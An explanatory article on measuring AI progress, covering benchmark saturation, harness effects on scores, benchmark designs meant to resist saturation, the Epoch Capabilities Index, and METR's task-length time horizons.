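The count of 29 is less reliable than it looks. Using n instead of √n in the index left the benchmarks in almost the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same one of the study's five bands. The index also ignores how close scores are to the maximum. The Decoder lists scores of 0.37%, 0.26%, 0.25% and 0.00% at ARC-AGI-3's launch. Putting the highest and lowest into the formula, with the benchmark's 135 games as n, gives 0.96, the same as for the models at 88–90%. Four months later, scores on ARC-AGI-3 differed by more than 20 points.

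Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. That trend isn't statistically significant by itself, but age was still a consistent predictor when the researchers analysed all the properties together. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because of how the saturation index is calculated. With 40,000 questions instead of 400, the index for scores of 88–90% falls from 0.96 to 0.66, just under the threshold.

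Several supposed safeguards made no clear difference:

- **Private questions.** Benchmarks with private test sets were about as saturated as public ones. But only 4 of the 60 had private test sets, so the study can't rule out a useful effect.
- **Answer format.** Open-ended questions did no better than multiple choice. This comparison is stronger, with 31 benchmarks against 28 of similar age.
- **Several languages.** Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated, but they were also 16 months younger on average.

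Benchmarks written by experts held up better than others of a similar age. One of the study's examples was ARC-AGI, whose first version has since saturated too, with Opus 5 scoring 97.5%.

### Five benchmark histories

The table tracks five well-known benchmarks. ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, uses fixed visual puzzles instead of games. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert-written questions from many academic subjects. A dagger (†) marks a change in the tasks, and a double dagger (‡) marks a change in the harness, the software that connects a model to a test.

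| Benchmark | Released | Best score at release | Later scores | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 33% | 80.9% by February 2026, when OpenAI stopped using it | ‡ Epoch AI upgraded its harness in February 2026 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | Under 10% | Over 50% in April 2026 (Claude Mythos Preview) | † Organisers cut the set to 2,500 questions in 2025; ‡ some scores allow tools such as web search |
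| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Single digits | 90.4% in July 2026 (Claude Opus 5) | |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | About 5% | 31% in January 2026 (GPT-5.2 Pro); 97.6% in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra) † | † Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7 in June 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Under 1% | 30.2% in July 2026 (Claude Opus 5); 62.7% and 99.9% ‡ in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra) | ‡ The 99.9% comes from a harness that preserves the model's reasoning |

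Whether a benchmark is saturated can depend on the harness used to run it. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 come from the same day but from different harnesses. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves, while its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. From medium to maximum reasoning effort, Astra's scores ranged from 38.6% to 62.7% with the Standard harness, but only from 98.4% to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which left almost no room to measure improvement.

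OpenAI had already made the case for such a change in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with OpenAI's settings and 7.8% with the official ones. The difference is almost fivefold, not threefold, so the two scores may come from different sets of games. ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet accepted general-purpose settings that any customer can use, but ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark. Scores on SWE-bench Verified also improved significantly after the upgrade described in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. A chart that mixed old and new results would show a jump that did not come from a new model.

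Faster progress also gives researchers less time to measure it. On the S-curve, going from 10% to 90% takes 4.4 units of ability. A benchmark would stay in that range for 4.4 years if ability rose by one unit a year, and for 2.2 years if it rose by two. Designers can extend the range with harder questions, and statisticians can join several benchmarks into one scale, but each benchmark is still useful for only a short period. On ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness, the best score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% between July and September 2026, which left time for only a few models in between.

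## How can a benchmark be built to stay ahead of the models?

Benchmark designers have six main ways to keep a test useful for longer. They can start with much harder questions, use problems that nobody has solved, use a scale with no maximum score, keep replacing the questions, rate models against one another, or track how well a model predicts text. Each method has drawbacks, and some make it hard to compare scores from different years, a comparison that any estimate of the rate of progress requires.

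### Start far above current ability

Ofir Press, a co-creator of SWE-bench, suggests aiming for a launch score of "-200%". Scores can't go below zero, but El Filali and Bedar (2026) explain in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that the questions should be so hard that today's models would still score zero even if they became three times better. They recommend a less extreme target, a launch score between 0.1% and 10%.

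On the S-curve, if the best model starts at 0.1% on a benchmark, it must gain 9.1 units of ability to reach 90%, compared with 4.4 if it starts at 10%. If models gain one unit a year, the harder benchmark lasts more than twice as long. But the best model's score stays below 10% for the first 4.7 years and barely moves during that time.

Scores of zero don't show a trend. On a test with 41 problems, a model that can solve 7% of such problems has a 5% chance of solving none, and a model that can solve 0.1% of them will almost always score zero. Both could therefore get the same score, even though they are more than four years apart at a rate of one unit a year.

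SWE-bench started with more room for improvement. Konwinski (2024), in *ai benchmarks should be like unit tests*, reported a best score of 12.5% in May 2024, with the runner-up at 3.8%. He compared a good benchmark to a unit test (a small check on a piece of software) that fails until somebody builds the missing feature.

A low launch score doesn't guarantee a long life, though. FrontierMath Tier 4 started much lower than SWE-bench Verified but had a slightly shorter life. Models may have been improving faster during that time, so this isn't a fair test of launching with a low score. The spread of difficulty matters as well as the average. If all the questions are about equally hard, models will start solving them all at about the same time.

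METR covers a wide range of difficulty by using tasks that take people from seconds to many hours, but long tasks are expensive to calibrate. Lee (2026) calculates in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that paying one programmer to complete a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000.

shash42, in *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, thinks that designers shouldn't try to minimise launch scores in the first place. They should list every way of raising the score, because developers will eventually find the easiest one. This is good advice, since a confusing format or a wrong answer key also produces a low launch score.

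### Use unsolved problems

If nobody has solved a problem, its solution can't be in a model's training data. Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems has 50 unsolved problems from working mathematicians. Each solution is hard to find but easy to check, such as a graph with certain properties, and each problem comes with a program that checks answers. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), each model gets four attempts per problem, and a mathematician has to confirm a solution before it enters the headline count.

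Epoch AI also sorts the problems by significance. Its *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes how AI solved a problem in the "Moderately Interesting" category, a conjecture from a 2019 paper whose two authors had tried several times to settle it.

The main expense is paying mathematicians, according to Epoch AI's *Open Problems*. Epoch AI sells access to the verifiers to help pay them, and OpenAI is so far the only buyer. This may give OpenAI an advantage, because a developer with a verifier can check as many candidate answers as it likes.

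Verifiers have limits too. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) notes that most open problems ask for a general proof, which no simple program can check. Epoch AI removed two problems in July 2026 because their verifiers might have missed correct solutions. It also estimates that 10–40% of the problems have no solution of the required form, which would put the highest possible score between 60% and 90%.

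FrontierMath Erdős avoids this by requiring proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Thomas Bloom, who runs a catalogue of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 conjectures that he considered especially difficult and interesting. A model can prove or disprove a conjecture, so false conjectures still have a correct answer. It gets one attempt at each, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

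A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none, so the benchmark couldn't rank those four. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets.

| Problem | Counted in the official score? | Successful attempts in total | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Yes | 6 of 6 | $47–271 |
| 126 | Yes | 4 of 4 | $154–249 |
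| 1 | No | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | No | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | No | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the official run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems solved. Another 172 attempts on 56 other problems produced no solutions.

The score also depends on the budget. Astra disproved the conjecture in Problem 1 during the official run, but Epoch AI didn't count the solution because it went over the budget. Epoch AI had initially priced Astra's usage too low, and at the correct prices the solution cost $405. With a limit of $500, Astra would have scored 3 out of 68.

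Checking a proof in Lean makes it almost certain that the proof is correct, but it also makes the task harder, because a model can find a correct argument and still score zero if it can't write that argument in Lean. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, the written proof was 18 pages long. The later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the written proof could cite.

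The headroom is already shrinking. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the benchmark's 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026, two months after its launch. Many of the solutions came from a collection of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released on 6 October. Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that OpenAI had its model try about 4,000 problems and used an average of three hours of computing per solution found. Famous problems may not stay open either. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November.

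Once a solution is public, later models may have trained on it. Epoch AI can drop such problems and compare all models on the rest, but this would also change past results. Without the 17 solved problems, Astra's official score falls from 2 out of 68 to 0 out of 51, which removes the only difference between the first five models' scores.

### Score without a ceiling

Some tasks have no natural top score. For example, Anthropic asks its models to speed up code that trains a small AI model. The score is the old running time divided by the new one. The best result rose from about 3x in May 2025 to about 52x in April 2026, a factor of 17 in 11 months. If the growth was exponential, the score doubled about every 2.7 months.

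That doesn't mean ability doubled every 2.7 months. One good idea might take a program from 3x to 6x, while going from 52x to 104x might take many. The speedup also depends on how inefficient the original code was, and there is usually a limit. If the original program uses 1% of a computer's capacity, the same calculation can't run more than 100 times faster on that computer.

Some mathematical problems have a ceiling. In one problem about sums and differences of whole numbers, a 1969 theorem showed that a certain exponent could not exceed 2, but for more than 50 years the best constructions barely exceeded 1.1. In July 2026, Tencent announced that its researchers had reached exactly 2 with help from an AI agent. If the result holds, the exponent cannot be improved further.

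Checking a speed-up is cheap compared with hiring mathematicians, but testers have to confirm that the faster code does the same job, because a program could also halve its running time by skipping half the training.

In Epoch AI's MirrorCode, a model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. Testers compare the copy's output with the original's, so nobody has to write an answer key. Designers can make the benchmark harder by choosing larger programs, but these take longer to run and test. A model may also remember some of the code if it was public. And the tasks are better specified than most software projects, which don't start with a finished version of the product.

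### Replace the questions continually

LiveBench adds new questions regularly, drawing on recent material such as mathematics competitions. LiveCodeBench collects programming-contest problems and records when each one appeared, so testers can score a model only on problems published after its training data ends. If the model does much better on older problems of similar difficulty, it has probably memorised some of them.

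First Proof applies the same idea to research mathematics. Mathematicians contribute problems from their own work that they have solved but never published. In the second round, four AI systems attempted ten problems. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that the best system solved six.

Benchmarks that use fresh questions and expert grading take a lot of work. Adamczewski and Bloom describe thirty referees who graded 39 submissions across ten problems, with two or three referees for each submission. That makes 78 to 117 reviews, and the organisers need a similar effort for every new system. The result is still imprecise, because a system that solves 6 of the 10 problems has a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 88% for its true success rate.

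Changing the questions also means that new scores can't be compared directly with old ones. Suppose the best model scores 60% in January and a new model scores 60% on different questions in July. If the July questions are 0.4 units harder, the new model is 0.4 units better, but the scores alone show no improvement. Testers can fix this by running the old model on the new questions, if its developer still offers it.

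New questions prevent leaks but don't by themselves leave more room for scores to rise. If next year's contest is no harder than this year's, a model that solves every problem this year will probably do so next year too.

### Rate models against one another

Elo ratings come from chess. In a chatbot arena such as LMSYS's, people see two models' answers to the same request and pick the better one. The difference between the models' ratings gives the expected win rate:

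expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−rating difference / 400))

A model rated 100 points higher should win 64% of the time, and one rated 400 points higher should win 91%. This is the same S-curve as before in different units, with one unit of ability equal to about 174 points.

In the simplest version, the winner of each comparison takes points from the loser, so the average rating stays the same however good the models become. If 32 points are at stake, a favourite with an expected win rate of 64% gains 11.5 points for a win and loses 20.5 for a defeat.

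Three models might be rated 826, 1,000 and 1,174. A year later, three new models replace them, each one unit better than its predecessor. The gaps between the models are the same as before, so the ratings are again 826, 1,000 and 1,174 despite the improvement.

Keeping an old model in the pool would show the improvement, but only for a while. If models improve by one unit a year, then after four years the newest model beats the old one about 98% of the time. At that point, winning 99 comparisons out of 100 instead of 98 would raise the estimated gap by about 120 points. Comparing each model with slightly older and slightly newer ones is more precise, but small errors add up along the chain.

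Ratings based on human votes have no maximum score, but their usefulness is limited by how well people can judge the answers. People can't reliably choose the better of two proofs if they can't follow either, and they may prefer the one that looks better. El Filali and Bedar note that human preferences can favour long or assertive answers over accurate ones. A developer can therefore raise a model's rating by training it to write in the style that voters like.

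### Track how well a model predicts text

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring AI progress without test questions. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* argues that developers should publish their models' perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

A language model reads text in short pieces called tokens and gives every possible next token a probability. Log-perplexity is the average penalty for the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

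log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln(probability given to each actual token)

N is the number of tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would have a log-perplexity of 0. Perplexity is e raised to the log-perplexity, and lower is better for both.

OpenAI measures this before a model's later training, on a fixed set of the company's own code that the model hasn't trained on. The table converts OpenAI's figures into the average probability (geometric mean) the model gave the correct token, assuming the figures use natural logarithms.

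| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability | Ability that OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later, unnamed model | 0.76 | 47% | New results on open mathematics problems |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

Perplexity gives even weak models a meaningful score, and every token in the test set adds information. Running the test is also cheap compared with hiring experts, though OpenAI acknowledges that publishing the results helps its competitors.

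Pachocki wants developers to agree not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he didn't set a first limit or a date. Microsoft has since published a figure of 0.819 for its own model, MAI-2 Base, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

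Microsoft's figure is comparable only because OpenAI shared its test set and both companies split text into tokens in the same way. Suppose one model's tokens average four bytes and its log-perplexity is 0.80. A second model predicts the whole text equally well, but its tokens average three bytes. It makes a third more predictions, so the same total penalty works out to 0.60 per token. Dividing the total by the number of bytes instead gives both models the same score, about 0.29 bits per byte. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested this measure for future comparisons.

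More seriously, perplexity misses everything a model gains after its initial training. OpenAI admits that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. Zvi points out that OpenAI's chart showed little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. Yet GPT-5, which came out between them, scores 24 points higher than GPT-4 on the ECI. If developers agreed to limit only perplexity, they could keep making models more capable in other ways.

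The trend is also hard to interpret because nobody knows the lowest achievable value. Some text is unpredictable, so even a perfect predictor would score above 0. If the floor is 0.60, going from 0.99 to 0.91 removes about a fifth of the avoidable penalty, while going from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half. If the floor is 0.30, the shares are 12% and 17%. The second fall of 0.08 could therefore be a much bigger advance than the first, or only a slightly bigger one.

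A company could lower its model's perplexity by training on more text that resembles the test set. Keeping the test set secret would make this harder, but outsiders would then have to trust whoever ran the test.

### Comparing the designs

| Design | Headroom | Comparability over years | Cost | Certainty of the right answer | Resistance to targeted training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard questions | Large, but with no trend at zero | Good if the questions stay the same | High | Moderate, since experts make mistakes | Low once developers know the format |
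| Unsolved problems | Large but unpredictable | Poor, because the set shrinks | High | Very high with Lean, lower with verifiers | High until solutions appear |
| Scores without a ceiling | Large, up to a physical or mathematical limit | Good with the same task and hardware | Moderate | High with careful checks | Low if the task is known |
| New questions | Depends on how hard they are | Poor unless testers rerun old models | High and recurring | High for contests, lower for referees' grades | High against leaks, lower against practice |
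| Elo ratings | Limited by what judges can notice | Poor without a chain of older models | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Perplexity | Unknown | Good with the same text and tokens | Low | Very high | Moderate with a secret test set |

Perplexity looks like the best choice for tracking a long-term trend, because it takes little compute to measure and its scale can stay fixed for years. But it can't show whether a model has learned to break into a computer network, and it wouldn't have shown most of the gains from reasoning. To measure those, researchers still need tasks, preferably ones that developers haven't seen, so they will have to keep replacing benchmarks.

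A new benchmark can continue the trend from an old one if the two overlap, meaning that several models score in the middle range of both. FrontierMath Tier 4 and FrontierMath Erdős didn't overlap at first, because even Astra, which scored near the top of the scale on Tier 4, scored near the bottom on Erdős.

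## How are many short-lived benchmarks joined into one scale?

Ho and colleagues used overlaps between their 38 benchmarks to put them all on one scale. The benchmarks range from a word-prediction test released in 2016 to a test of AI research assistants released in June 2025. An old model and a new one may have no useful test in common, but a chain of models and tests between them can still show how far apart they are.

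### Ability, difficulty and slope

The S-curve formula used so far gives each AI model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty. Ho and colleagues add a slope for each benchmark:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model still scores 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with ability around that point. Going from 10% to 90% takes 4.4 units of ability with a slope of 1, 2.2 units with a slope of 2, and 8.8 units with a slope of 0.5. A benchmark has a steep slope if its questions are all about equally hard and a gentle one if it mixes easy questions with hard ones.

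Suppose that three models take two tests, both with a slope of 1.

| | Test X | Test Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | Not tested |
| Model B | 88% | 12% |
| Model C | Not tested | 50% |

We can set model A's ability at 0. A scores 50% on benchmark X, so X's difficulty is also 0. Model B scores 88% on X, so its ability is 2, because 1 / (1 + exp(−2)) is 0.88. B scores 12% on benchmark Y, so Y's difficulty is two units above B's ability, at 4. Model C scores 50% on Y, so its ability is also 4, which places it four units above A even though A and C share no test.

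The formula also predicts the missing scores. A should get about 2% on Y, and C should get about 98% on X. If C scored only 80% on X, either the slopes would be wrong or a single ability wouldn't describe these models well.

The estimated distances between models depend heavily on the slopes. If Y's slope were 0.5, B's score of 12% would put B four units below Y's difficulty, and C would be six units above A instead of four. We can't tell which slope is right from the scores in the table, but we could by giving both tests to another model. A model three units above A would score 95% on X in either case, but on Y it would score 27% if the slope is 1 and 18% if the slope is 0.5.

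### Fitting all the scores together

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible model-benchmark pairs. Many chains connect any two models, and the chains don't agree exactly. So a computer fits all the scores together, again by least squares, to find the abilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. A small penalty on large values stops the estimates from growing without limit, as they otherwise could for a model with perfect scores. The fit takes a few seconds. In tests on scores left out of the fit, the typical error was about 10 percentage points.

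Scores alone can't determine where the scale's zero is or how large its units are. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves all the predictions the same, and so does doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in the same two ways. Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which left 253 numbers to estimate: 179 abilities, 37 difficulties and 37 slopes.

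The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute. GPT-5 would get the same estimated ability if OpenAI had released it in 2020, so a steady rise in ability over time is a finding rather than an assumption of the formula. Researchers can also compare the estimated abilities with training compute afterwards without circular reasoning. Ho and colleagues did this and estimated that the training compute needed for a given ability fell about sixfold each year, though the range was very wide, from no reduction to fiftyfold.

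The method resembles item response theory, a statistical model that testing organisations use to compare people who sat different versions of an exam. A common form of the theory uses the same formula to calculate the chance that a person answers a question correctly, and each question has its own difficulty and slope. Ho and colleagues applied the formula to whole benchmarks instead of individual questions, because many publish only an average score. This let them include many more benchmarks than earlier studies that applied item response theory to AI.

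One drawback of using averages is that each counts as a single data point, so MMLU's 16,000 questions carry no more weight than a test with 50. Splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would roughly double the weight of the skills it tests, without changing any questions.

### What a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index means

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) started from the same formula but uses different units and continually adds new data. On the paper's scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. On the ECI, they score 130 and 150, so one of the paper's units equals about 24 ECI points. Epoch AI scores a model only if it has at least four benchmark results, and it leaves out Elo ratings because the formula needs scores between 0% and 100%.

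An ECI of 150 means little by itself, so Epoch AI suggests working out what a model with that ECI would score on familiar benchmarks. This table shows real results from an early edition of the index on three mathematics benchmarks: GSM8K (school word problems), OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems) and the easier tiers of FrontierMath.

| Model | ECI | GSM8K | Mock AIME | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 |
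|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 96.0 | 11% | | |
| Llama 2-70B | 116.8 | 70% | | |
| GPT-4 | 125.7 | 92% | 1% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | | 7% | 1% |
| o1-mini | 136.8 | | 47% | 1% |
| o3 | 144.3 | | 84% | 10% |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | | 87% | 25% |

How much one point on the scale adds to a benchmark score depends on the benchmark and on where the model is on that benchmark's curve. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, a difference of 20 points on the scale, the Mock AIME score rose from 7% to 87%. If that rise followed the formula, one point added about 1.5 percentage points at the start and more than 5 in the middle. Over the same 20 points, the FrontierMath score rose by only 24 percentage points.

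Because the curve is nearly flat at both ends, a model's ECI depends mostly on the benchmarks where it scores in the middle.

A point can also be interpreted in terms of task length. When the index launched, Epoch AI found that a gain of about 5 points accompanied a doubling of METR's time horizon, so one point corresponded to tasks about 15% longer. Epoch AI also describes the scale as linear, so in theory a 10-point gain is equally impressive at 100 and at 140, but that depends on the S-curve having the right shape.

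### Why a model's score can change after its release

A model's ECI can change even if nobody tests that model again, because Epoch AI estimates the abilities of all models and the difficulties and slopes of all benchmarks together. In the example with two tests, new results might show that Y's slope is 0.5 rather than 1. C's ability would then rise from 4 to 6, even though its only score is still 50%.

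In the early edition above, o3 scored 144.3, almost 6 points behind GPT-5. By September 2026, Epoch AI had o3 at 147.1, less than 3 points behind. The rate of progress between those two models is therefore about twice as high in the early edition as in the later one.

Changes in method can also change scores. The news site Aigazine reports that the index now uses each model's best result across settings, instead of scoring each setting separately. The early edition had two scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 138.1 without extended reasoning and 142.5 with it. The September edition has one, 146.9, though the change in method may explain only part of the rise.

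A revision can even change which models were on the frontier. The December 2025 table in the first section gives Gemini 1.5 Pro a score of 132.3 in May 2024, which kept Claude 3.5 Sonnet off the frontier. The September 2026 edition lists two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, with scores of 127.2 for the May version and 132.7 for the September version. The older table had probably combined the first version's date with the second version's score. In the newer edition, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is on the frontier. Researchers measuring a trend should therefore take all their scores from the same edition.

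### The leading models and their uncertainty

In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee ranks GPT-6 Astra first with an ECI of 166, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. The 1 September 2026 edition, from just before Astra's release, gives a sense of how uncertain such scores are.

| Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
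| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| o1 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 149.6 | 148.6–150.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

These intervals come from a bootstrap, which refits the index many times on resampled data and measures how much the scores vary. GPT-5 has no interval because its score is 150 by definition. GPT-5.1, which scores close to GPT-5, has an interval about 2 points wide, while the leaders' intervals are about 6 points wide. This is probably because the anchors fix the scale between 130 and 150, and nothing fixes it above that.

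Astra's 2-point lead over Fable 5.1 is small compared with intervals like these. But overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are tied. If the index has the wrong slope for a hard benchmark, all the leading models' scores may be too high or too low together, which leaves the gaps between them much the same. To judge a lead, researchers need the uncertainty of the difference between two models' scores rather than of each score. To provide this, Epoch AI has since switched to a Bayesian model, which starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown and narrows it using the data. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, explains that the new version has better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons.

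Tim H (2026) argues in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the new method has at least one weakness. An S-curve never quite reaches 100%, so statisticians often replace a perfect score with a slightly lower one. The choice of replacement is arbitrary but can greatly change a model's estimated capability. With a slope of 1, a score of 99% puts a model 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99.9% puts it 6.9 units above.

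### One number for many skills

The formula gives each model a single ability, as if a model that is better at mathematics must be better at programming by the same amount. Real models differ from this in consistent ways, so Epoch AI also publishes separate scores for some subjects. Astra leads the general index, with Fable 5.1 its closest rival. According to Lee, Astra scores a record 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scores 167.

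These scores are relative to other AI models. Astra's 170 means it does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a model with a general ECI of 170 normally would. It doesn't mean Astra is better at mathematics than at programming by human standards.

Anthropic's models have long shown the opposite pattern to Astra's. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude scored higher on software than on the general index, and lower on mathematics. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within a point of their general scores.

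Ho and colleagues found similar differences between predicted and actual scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. They also cite an analysis by Greg Burnham, who found that it takes two numbers to explain most of the variation in benchmark scores. The first was close to general capability. The second, which Burnham called "Claudiness", was high for models that are good at programming but weak at vision and mathematics.

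Like a plain average, the fitted score can hide a large gain in one skill. Suppose a model takes eight benchmarks, all with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, and scores 50% on seven of them and 98% on the eighth. The eighth result alone would imply an ability of almost 4. But if the difficulties and slopes stay the same, a least-squares fit to all eight gives an ability of only 0.24, which corresponds to the model's average score of 56%.

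The general ECI may miss gains in hacking altogether. Epoch AI publishes a separate cybersecurity score and notes that many of the benchmarks behind it don't count towards the general ECI, so a model could improve greatly on those benchmarks without raising its general score. Highly specialised models can also get a low ECI despite being very good at their speciality.

### Does the choice of benchmarks matter?

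Ho and colleagues repeated their analysis 100 times, leaving out a random selection of benchmarks each time. The median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as the 0.55 from the full set, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64. So the trend doesn't seem to depend on any small group of benchmarks. But this test can't show whether different kinds of benchmarks would give a different result. The full set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge, and so do most random selections from it.

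Selective reporting is another risk. If a developer tests a model on eight benchmarks and publishes only the four best results, the model will look better than it is. Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself and collects results from independent leaderboards, which publish bad scores as well as good ones. This reduces selective reporting but doesn't correct for models trained for particular tests. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, tailor their models to benchmarks more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far those models are behind the best proprietary ones.

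To look for both problems, Ho and colleagues split recent benchmarks by whether any major developer had published a score on them. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks with published scores, equivalent to about two and a half months of progress. Random splits often produced differences almost as large, so the result wasn't statistically significant. This is only mildly reassuring, because the comparison used just 19 benchmarks and could easily have missed a modest effect.

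### Weak links between eras

Long chains accumulate errors. If each link may be off by half a unit and the errors are independent, the typical error is one unit after four links and two units after sixteen. If the errors all point in the same direction, they add up to two units after four links and eight after sixteen.

Some of the links in the ECI are weak. In the data behind the table of mathematics scores, only five models have results on both GSM8K and Mock AIME. They score 82–92% on GSM8K and 1–7% on Mock AIME, so all of them are close to the flat end of at least one curve, and their results alone would connect the two tests poorly. The index can also connect the tests through other benchmarks, which is the main advantage of fitting everything at once.

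The newest benchmarks have a similar problem. Most models score near zero on them, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates their difficulty. Until more results arrive, the method may then overrate the first model that does well on a new benchmark.

Data from before 2023 is especially sparse. When Ho and colleagues added about 100 older scores, their estimate of the average rate of progress fell from 0.55 units a year to 0.42. Progress may have been slower in earlier years, or the older estimates may be wrong. With these scores included, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is 1.0, although many people found the first step more impressive. This may be because people saw many intermediate models before GPT-5, or because the estimate for GPT-3 is unreliable.

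Other choices made less difference. Ho and colleagues estimated similar model abilities when they anchored the scale to a benchmark other than WinoGrande. They also found that a straight line that stops at 0% and 100% predicted scores about as well as the S-curve, so the data can't show which shape is right.

A better test is whether the abilities can predict something that wasn't part of the fit. Ho and colleagues compared them with METR's time horizons, which weren't used in the fit, and found a closer match than for most individual benchmarks. The R² was 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 benchmarks with enough data to check. FrontierMath had a higher R², 0.97, but with only about ten models to compare. The combined score therefore seems to capture something beyond the benchmarks that went into it, at least for the software tasks that METR uses.

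## What does the length of tasks AI completes show?

METR's time horizon measures AI progress in a familiar unit, hours of human work. A model with a time horizon of four hours succeeds about half the time on a certain kind of task, mostly in software, that takes skilled people about four hours. This doesn't mean that the model works for four hours, or that it can do anything a person could do in that time.

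### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR times people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, then runs a model on the same tasks and records how often it succeeds. It fits an S-curve that relates the model's success rate to the logarithm of the human time, which serves as the measure of difficulty. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. METR also publishes the time for an 80% success rate.

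The formula is the one behind the ECI, with hours in place of abstract units:

success rate = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × log₂(time horizon / human time)))

The ECI estimates a benchmark's difficulty from models' scores, whereas METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, so it can express a model's ability in hours.

Here are invented results for a model that attempts 80 tasks of four different lengths.

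| Human time | Tasks solved | Success rate | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 18 of 20 | 90% | 91% |
| 1 hour | 16 of 20 | 80% | 76% |
| 4 hours | 9 of 20 | 45% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 5 of 20 | 25% | 23% |

The curve that makes these results most probable has a slope of 0.59. It passes through 50% at 3.9 hours and 80% at 46 minutes, so the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. METR found roughly the same ratio for real models. If the curve holds for very short tasks, this model would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take people about a minute or less.

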